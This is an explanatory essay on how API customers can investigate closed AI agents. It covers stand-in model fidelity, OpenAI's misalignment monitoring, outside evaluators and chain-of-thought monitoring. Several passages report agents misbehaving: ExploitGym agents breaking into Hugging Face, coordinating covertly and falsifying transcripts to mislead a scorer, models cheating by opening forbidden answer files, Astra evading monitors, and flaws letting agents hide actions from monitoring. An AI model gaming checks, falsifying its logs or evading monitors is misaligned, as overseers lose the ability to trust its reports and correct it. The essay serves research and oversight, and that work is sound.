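Researchers who study a stand-in, or surrogate, hope that models trained on similar text work in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a well-known conjecture that large models converge on a shared representation of the world. If they do, we would learn something about GPT from a mechanism found in Qwen. Chlenski and colleagues point out that people seldom measure whether this happens, and they try to do so in their paper.

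They ran five models themselves: Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They used six more through APIs: three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models return no logprobs. Most of the results come from BoolQ, a benchmark in which the model reads a short passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false".

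For each prompt, the researchers computed the log-odds of the two answers:

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

This is a clever choice because it turns two logprobs into an exact reading of something inside the model. Each logprob is the token's logit minus a constant *C*, which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary and which an API customer can't work out. *C* is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

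log-odds = logit of "true" − logit of "false" = z·(u_true − u_false)

Here *z* is the model's final vector after normalisation, and the two *u*'s are the entries for "true" and "false" in the unembedding matrix. The result has the same form as a linear probe, with a direction that the vocabulary has fixed in advance. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, it is one number from a vector of 4,096. (In practice the researchers added up nine spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the equation approximate.)

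The researchers then compared models at three levels. Prediction fidelity measures whether two models' log-odds rise and fall together across prompts. Attribution fidelity does the same for the effect of deleting part of the prompt. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities, so it covers only the five models they ran on their own hardware. The usual score is r², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in one model's numbers is explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

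### Leaving out one sentence at a time

The researchers measured each sentence's effect by deleting it, a method called leave-one-out attribution:

attribution of sentence i = log-odds with the full prompt − log-odds without sentence i

A positive value means that the sentence pushed the model towards "true".

An invented example shows what can go wrong with a stand-in. Suppose the shop gives a model three sentences and asks, "Did the refund fail?" The closed model and the stand-in both answer "true" with a probability of 0.90 and "false" with 0.10, so both have log-odds of log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Without the sentence about the missing reply, the closed model's probability of "true" falls to 0.60, and its log-odds to 0.41. The attribution is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. The other values come from the same calculation:

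| Sentence removed | Closed model: P(true) | Closed model: attribution | Stand-in: P(true) | Stand-in: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shop requested a refund of $60." | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "The payment service did not reply within 30 seconds." | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| "Two earlier requests failed today." | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.58 |

The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but the closed model relies mostly on the timeout, while the stand-in relies mostly on the earlier failures. Across the three sentences, the r² between their attributions is only 0.04. A shop that had studied the stand-in would clean up the history of failed requests, but its agent would still treat timeouts as failures.

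### Agreement on answers and on reasons

On BoolQ, the median r² over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Between the five models that Chlenski and colleagues ran themselves and the six behind APIs, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. When single words were removed instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Across all their tests, which included three other benchmarks, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

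Random noise explains very little of this, since the repeat runs show that two models with identical attributions would still have scored at least 0.913. Some of the agreement was also fairly uninformative. When the researchers shuffled attributions between sentences that had the same role and position in prompts where the models gave the same answers, an r² of 0.175 remained. Most of this came from deleting the question, which makes any model less sure of its answer. For sentences from the passage alone, attribution fidelity was 0.404, and shuffling reduced it to 0.017.

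Models can reach the same answer by different routes because a passage often contains several clues, and a model may know the answer from training and barely need the passage. Chlenski and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. Deleting a sentence moves the final vector *z*, and the attribution depends on how far it moves and how well the movement lines up with the true-minus-false direction. Among the five open models, the distances agreed well (0.843) but the alignments agreed poorly (0.201). They suggest that training pushes models to agree along the directions that decide likely outputs and lets them differ more elsewhere.

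The November 2026 version of the paper acknowledges weaknesses in this account. Much of the agreement on distance comes from instructions, because deleting one moves every model's vector a long way. For passage sentences alone, the agreement drops to 0.599. The attributions for those sentences also agree better than the alignments do, so poor alignment can't be the full explanation.

The same version changes how one should read the gap between 0.718 and 0.451. Two models that score most true statements around +5 and most false ones around −5 will have a high r² even if their scores are unrelated within each group. Prediction fidelity therefore rewards models for getting the same questions right. Attributions don't have this advantage, because the correct answer is the same before and after the deletion and its effect largely cancels. When the researchers separated the prompts by correct answer,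 the gap narrowed and then reversed:

| BoolQ prompts included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The bottom two rows show that two models can both be right while differing a great deal in how sure they are. Every answer in those rows is the same, so they don't show that the models agree on reasons more than on answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* claimed in an earlier abstract that prediction fidelity substantially overstates agreement on causes, and anyone who quotes that claim should know about this table. The result in the right-hand column is more robust. In all five rows, one model's attributions typically account for between 43% and 56% of the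 variation in another's.

Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, the ranking by prediction fidelity closely matched the ranking by attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94). Choosing a model from the same family helped only a little.

### Attention looks the same and explains little

Anyone examining a stand-in model will probably look at its attention weights early on, because they show how strongly each position draws on the text before it. Averaged over all layers, these weights were very similar across the five open models, with a median r² of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers did not resemble any other model's, attended to much the same sentences as the larger ones.

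Attention weights predicted almost nothing about which way a sentence would push another model's answer, with a median r² of 0.002. That comparison is slightly unfair, since attributions can be negative and attention weights can't. When the sign was ignored, attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in how much each sentence mattered, or 14% for passage sentences. A model can attend strongly to a sentence for information that has no bearing on whether it answers "true" or "false".

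Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access–validity inversion. Attention, which only someone with access to the internals can measure, was very stable across models but predicted causes poorly, whereas deleting sentences, which any customer with logprobs can do, captures causes by design. The inversion doesn't always hold, because one internal measurement did better. The distance that a deletion moved the stand-in's final vector accounted for 0.425 of the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences. The researchers didn't test activation patching, steering or sparse-autoencoder features, which are the internal tools that most people would want to use. They think sparse-autoencoder features might transfer badly, because training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model can produce different features.

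### When a stand-in works

A stand-in can do well on some prompts even if it does less well on average. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence in a passage. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on any single sentence, which a team can calculate without using the closed model. The two models had the same top sentence for 82% of prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, guessing at random would have matched 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time.

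This held for all six models behind APIs, and also when Llama 3.1 8B was the stand-in. On these prompts, Qwen predicted a hosted model's answers about as well as another hosted model would have. The stand-in's confidence was less useful, since the stand-in was no more likely to share the target's top sentence on the prompts where it was most confident.

The method works best where a team needs it least. The stand-in answered "true" on more than four fifths of the prompts in the top third, usually because one sentence stated the answer. A "false" answer often rests on something the passage doesn't mention, and deleting sentences can't reveal that. Mistakes are a bigger problem because most investigations are about them. When the target was wrong and Qwen made the same mistake, the two models shared a top sentence on 66% to 80% of the prompts in the top third. When the target was wrong and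 Qwen was right, this fell to between 40% and 49%, no better than on ordinary prompts, so a stand-in that wouldn't have sent the second refund is a poor guide to why GPT-6 Astra did.

A smaller experiment suggests that a system prompt tuned on one model may not help another. The researchers tried ten alternative system prompts on 400 prompts from ANLI, a benchmark on whether one statement follows from another. The new system prompts made the models' answers more alike, raising the mean r² from 0.385 to 0.480, but the resulting changes in log-odds were barely correlated between models, with an r² of 0.092. The r² for these changes was only 0.095 even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and gave very similar answers. A system prompt optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average.

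### The difficulty of checking

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a stand-in's fidelity instead of assuming it. This is sensible, but to check whether the stand-in's attributions match the closed model's, a team has to measure the closed model's attributions, and then it no longer needs the stand-in for those prompts. The stand-in would be most useful for questions that deletions can't answer, such as which layer turns a timeout into a "failure", but the closed model provides no data to check those answers against. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't even compare attributions this way, because it returns no logprobs.

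The check is also least complete where the closed model is most certain, because the APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model gave one answer nearly all the probability, the other answer could be missing from the list. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, the researchers typically had to leave out a quarter of the deletions.

A team could train the open-weight model to imitate the closed one, as researchers sometimes do with simpler surrogates. But this is very close to the distillation that model owners are trying to stop, and even if the two models gave the same answers, they might compute them differently.

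A more modest use of an open model is to find ideas to test on the closed one. If patching an open model suggested that the words "no reply" make it respond as if something had failed, the shop would have reason to try rewording that error message for its real agent. Any improvement would be observed in the closed model itself, so it would count whether or not the two models share a mechanism.

### From one-word answers to long runs

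All of this evidence comes from tasks where the model picks one of two, three or four answers without first writing any reasoning, and the researchers read the probabilities at the first token. Chlenski and colleagues say that open-ended text will need new ways of scoring because it has no single pair of tokens to compare.

When the models act as agents, small differences between them compound, because each action changes what the model sees next. Suppose a stand-in chooses the same action as the closed model 95% of the time. Over 50 independent steps, the two would match at every step in only about 8% of runs (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). In the rest, they would end up in different situations, and comparing their reasons from then on would mean little.

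A team could avoid this by replaying the closed model's run. It would give the stand-in the recorded conversation up to the second refund call, ask for the next action, and then remove earlier tool results one at a time. This turns a long run into a series of multiple-choice questions much like BoolQ's, although each deletion means processing a very long prompt again. But the shop has only an encrypted copy of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning before the second call. The stand-in would have to choose without that reasoning or generate its own, and either way it would be responding to different text from the text that led to the refund.

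## The view that the model's owner should look on others' behalf

OpenAI can inspect both the reasoning and the activations that led to the second refund, so the shop could ask OpenAI to do this on its behalf without getting access itself.

Warning customers without sharing the model's internals would address most of the owners' reasons for secrecy, since a one-line warning wouldn't help anyone distill the model. An owner also has far more data than any one customer. With a million runs, it should have about 100 examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, which a single customer would probably miss.

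Customers who don't want to rely entirely on the owner's claims could use outside evaluators, whom the owner lets read confidential material on its premises. OpenAI now monitors some of its customers' agents and has begun to admit such evaluators, so there is some evidence of how well each approach works.

### How OpenAI monitors customers' agents

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when a mistake would be serious, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reviews the model's actions and its reasoning text, which the customer never gets. The guide doesn't mention activations. The checks are asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while they run.

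According to the company's help page, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system covers the Astra models in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. For API customers, the protection depends on how their software calls the model:

| How the customer calls the model | Does OpenAI monitor the run? | Can OpenAI stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
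| Responses API, with none of these | Yes, according to the developer guide | No, but it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

The Responses API is OpenAI's newer interface for model calls, and Chat Completions is the older one. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning over to later requests, and a WebSocket keeps a connection open between requests. If a request uses either of these or compaction, OpenAI can recognise that it continues an earlier conversation and refuse it.

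The two pages differ on the middle row. The help page lists as monitored only requests that use one of the three mechanisms, so a team that uses none of them may not get alerts.

When the system blocks a request, the API returns error 403 with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". The error can also arrive partway through a streamed reply. OpenAI tells customers to stop sending actions for that conversation, keep the records, and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It also warns them not to retry automatically, which many harnesses do by default when a request fails.

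An API customer can't resume a conversation that the system has stopped. ChatGPT users may be able to open a panel of findings, read an explanation and let the agent continue, but in some cases, such as on mobile, OpenAI may end the chat without a detailed explanation.

### From an alert to the ledger

To receive alerts, the customer gives OpenAI the address of one of its own servers (a webhook). OpenAI sends that server a message containing only an ID. The customer's software uses the ID to fetch the alert, with an API key that has permission to read the project's alerts. The alert contains a category of concern, the IDs of the request and the response, and sometimes a reason. Its "request_paused" field shows whether OpenAI registered a block.

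Suppose OpenAI had flagged the second refund. If the harness had saved response IDs in the shop's own trace, the shop could use the flagged response's ID to find the second refund request there. That part of the trace contains "call_2", which is also the reference on an entry in the payment service's ledger, so the shop would know which $60 to recover. Without its own trace, the shop would have nowhere to look up the ID.

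The shop still needs the idempotency key, because the second refund took one second and the money would already be gone. OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the system detects a problem, and that stopping a conversation doesn't undo anything. Even a "request_paused" value of "true" doesn't confirm that the agent stopped.

I would not expect the system to flag this case anyway. The agent correctly interpreted the employee's request to refund $60 but misinterpreted the timeout, which is a different kind of mistake from misinterpreting the request. Paying someone twice also isn't among OpenAI's examples.

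The reason given in an alert describes only the category of concern, and OpenAI says it isn't a transcript or a full investigation report. The reason can also be empty, including for customers with zero data retention, so a company that chose this setting to protect its customers' privacy may learn that something looked wrong but not what it was. OpenAI also cautions that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so a month without any doesn't prove that the agent behaved well.

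OpenAI acknowledges that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but the guide gives no error rates. These matter a great deal when real problems are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a real problem and the monitor catches 80% of those. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless runs, the share of alerts that are real is

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 14%

If it flags only 0.05% of harmless runs, the share rises to about 62%. A team would staff the two cases very differently, and OpenAI's customers can't tell which one they are in.

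API users could learn a little about the monitor by experiment. Each API project has its own alert setup, so a team could create a test project with fake data, lead an agent into deleting files it was instructed to keep, and count the alerts. This would only measure how often the monitor catches staged cases.

### The owners' other monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI described a similar system that it already had for its own staff's coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives the volume as tens of millions of interactions. It also calls the monitoring "real-time", which seems inconsistent with a review after the session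 ends.

The internal version has an important advantage because OpenAI's reviewers can presumably read the reasoning that caused the alarm, while a customer has to judge the case from a category and its own logs.

Two outside researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One was sent by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They tested the monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Agents could have used one vulnerability to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

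OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They tested the system on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so some of their findings may be out of date.

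The exercise is a good argument for inviting outsiders in, since they found things the owner had missed. It offers customers less reassurance, because they can't run such a test on the monitor used for their own agents, and it's unclear how much that monitor has in common with the internal one.

The probes that Anthropic and Google run on customers' traffic use activations instead. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic's probes flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, which asynchronous review can't guarantee. But the probes described so far are mostly meant to detect people misusing or hijacking a model, rather than an agent that honestly misreads its instructions.

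Probes might eventually help with this too. A monitor that reads reasoning depends on what the model writes down, and Booth notes that models can write selectively when they suspect someone is watching. Astra's reasoning has already become harder to monitor, which makes the owner's access to activations more valuable.

### What the Hugging Face transcripts revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an account of the break-in, is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from raw reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

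Someone with only Hugging Face's records could have worked out that the intruders used exposed credentials, uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on the company's servers. The transcripts suggested a stranger motive than the obvious guess, which was that the intruders wanted the answers to the test.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a particular vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a code that proves it got in. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store that they all used. One of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

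Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag in an unintended way. They hoped to find clues to how the scorer worked in other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal the answer keys.

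A false belief about a scorer doesn't appear in a list of commands, but it affects what OpenAI should fix. Restricting access to the answers would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the flags.

The same belief led many agents to study how to falsify their transcripts. They learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some falsification, always on a small scale. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

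This is a problem for anyone who would rely on action logs alone. In these runs, some tool-call entries were false, and the agents often described the plan to fake them in their reasoning. State checks and recordings made on a separate machine would be harder to fake, but the agents had also been trying to find and edit logs elsewhere. It is better to have both the reasoning and the records of actions. Here, though, the researchers needed text, and their account of the agents' motives didn't depend on activations.

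The investigation had serious limits. It was originally planned to last two days, and Reuters reports that the researchers received the more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The three researchers had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission in the report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

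OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the report's scope. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after its feedback. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. According to Reuters, they also disclosed that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and edited the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it means that OpenAI had influence over the text beyond its formal rights.

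According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would mean trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. This could take weeks or months.

### The promises of September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged "employee-like access".

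Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

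The companies were less generous once negotiations started. On 5 October, Reuters's unnamed sources said, both were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Two ideas under discussion were having the lab's employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

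Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether there were major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

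The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who reads training code at one lab will still remember it at the next. But the facts a competitor would want, such as how the company rewarded a model in training, are often the facts that explain why the model misbehaved.

### The four agreements with OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four are research organisations, but they have quite different jobs:

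| Organisation | Its task | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records from that run |
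| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor training and help OpenAI fix unwanted behaviour | Model internals, through its own interpretability software |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team can study the results, rewards and available reasoning from training runs, and can send its own prompts to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

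Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects those conclusions. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

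Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed of the organisations' own accounts. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

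Internal-only models may well be OpenAI's most capable, so this restriction is a considerable loss to the public. It matters less to API customers, who use the released models.

Goodfire's role comes closest to mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers will analyse a proprietary model's internals on the owner's premises, much as Casper and colleagues suggested auditors should. But their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which also has backing from Anthropic.

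Goodfire's recent research suggests what developers could achieve with access to a model's internals during training. The company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to detect signs of cheating inside the model and penalise them, which the company says sharply reduced cheating. Booth notes that Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. API customers would benefit if this kind of training made the models they use cheat less.

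### Does this count as independent?

Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

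OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The answer is fair for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, recalled watching auditors bargain for slightly better access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

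According to thezvi, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

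Evaluators have little leverage to ask for more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology abilities, agreed to five business days with Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that many evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

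Many evaluators also depend on the labs in less obvious ways. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it discloses that early access to models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close friends or partners at AI companies. In a field with a few dozen organisations, qualified people without such ties would be hard to find.

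I think the arrangements are still useful. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities, and the Hugging Face report was embarrassing for OpenAI even after redactions. The right to describe what the owner withheld also helps a lot, because readers can then discount the conclusions accordingly. But an evaluator to whom the owner can refuse access is in a weaker position than a financial auditor, who in many countries has a legal right to see a company's books.

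### What the law requires

Few laws give evaluators anything similar. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available. Models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe are exempt. The code is voluntary, but it is the EU's preferred way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

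California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. Lehane writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports two other California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

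At the federal level, the leading American AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in September that includes independent evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it includes no details on how the evaluations should work. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

All of these measures concern evaluators, and none would entitle an ordinary API customer to see its agent's reasoning or to have the owner investigate a bad refund.

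### A finding about the model, or about the shop's agent?

Even a thorough and honest evaluation might not apply to the customer's product. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems with many agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

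Some outside tests of hacking ability deliberately lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so they don't show how it ordinarily behaves in public products (OpenAI, 2026). An evaluation may also address a different question from the customer's. METR, for example, assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and its summary explicitly leaves out whether the model follows its intended goals.

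Tom's Guide reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but API customers can be less sure, because they write their own system prompts, connect their own tools and decide what their error messages say. The refund agent's setup differs from both the hacking test and ChatGPT, and because results in those two differed so much, they give little indication of how the agent would behave.

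Monitoring live traffic has the advantage here because it covers the agent the customer actually runs. The model's owner still doesn't know everything about the environment that agent works in. OpenAI can see that its model requested two refunds and can read the reasoning it generated between the requests, but the approval for a single $60 payment may exist only in the shop's records.

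## How much can be caught from traces without the raw reasoning

People who favour watching actions and people who want the model's owner to look inside it disagree first about how much the raw reasoning adds. An API customer loses little by never seeing it if tool calls, results and final messages are enough to catch nearly every bad run. But if many bad runs look like good ones until somebody reads the reasoning, the customer won't catch them, even with complete records of everything else.

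Researchers can test this by varying how much of each run they give the same monitor. The monitor is usually a second language model that checks the record for a particular behavior by the agent, such as cheating on a task. Most of this research calls the raw reasoning a chain of thought.

### One monitor, three views of a run

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) compared three versions of a monitor. One received only the model's reasoning, another received only its actions (the tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer), and the third received everything. An API customer's monitor is like the action-only version, except that it may also receive summaries of the reasoning.

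To grade the monitors, the researchers needed to know what the model had really done. They solved this in three ways, across 24 test environments:

- In intervention tests, they changed one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and asked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer.
- Process tests used maths and physics problems with only a few known solutions, each of which needs a particular theorem. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it.
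- Outcome tests had results that settle the question. Some of the coding tasks were impossible, for example, so a model whose code passed all the tests must have cheated.

The score, which they call g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs passed

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones scores 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. The score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, so it can fairly compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

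Scores on intervention tests need an adjustment because a single run can't show whether the intervention changed the outcome. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and the prompt adds that a professor favours D. The model picks D in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of every 85 runs that end in D, or 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the runs ending in D gets the maximum score of 1 for catching bad runs. One that flags 60% scores 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85.

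Guan and colleagues describe the action-only monitors as "middling". Monitors that read only the reasoning did significantly better, even though they couldn't see the tool calls or the final answer. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring the actions in almost every setting studied. Letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it had the reasoning, so a customer can't fully make up for the missing text by paying for a monitor that thinks longer.

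The same pattern appears in much smaller models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and finds action-only monitoring much weaker than monitoring with the reasoning. In several examples from a model with 1.4 billion weights, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced the model, even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning still mentioned the cue. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

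Many of the tests are about *why* a model gave an answer, which is obviously easier to tell from its reasoning. Operators more often want to know whether the agent paid the wrong sum or deleted the wrong file. The results are strong evidence that actions are a poor guide to a model's reasons, but weaker evidence that monitoring actions alone would miss most harm.

### Misconduct that shows in the actions

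OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests indicating that, for many kinds of severe misconduct, destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. It suggests that subtler misconduct is harder to identify this way. If a model does poorly on safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying to fail or wasn't good enough.

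In a newer test, OpenAI instructed models to carry out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, in a copy of its own systems alongside an ordinary coding task. Monitors that could see the actions were significantly better at detecting the sabotage than monitors that read only the reasoning, reversing the earlier ranking. Across its adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, including parts of the company's production system.

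The refund agent's mistake is easy to catch from its actions. A monitor can compare the trace, which records two successful $60 refunds, with the approval, which permits only one. The shop can detect the mistake without the raw reasoning, though it might need that reasoning to explain why the agent made it.

It would be harder to catch an agent that decides disputed claims more generously when customers mention that they are journalists. The agent approves a claim, pays the right amount and writes that the parcel arrived damaged. Every entry in the trace looks normal. The raw reasoning might mention the customer's job, and a monitor that read it could flag that claim.

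The shop can still test for this using the method of OpenAI's intervention tests, which measure a change's effect by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. The shop could run the same few hundred claims with and without the remark about journalism and compare the approval rates. This would show whether the agent favours journalists, and by how much, but not which of last month's claims it approved for that reason.

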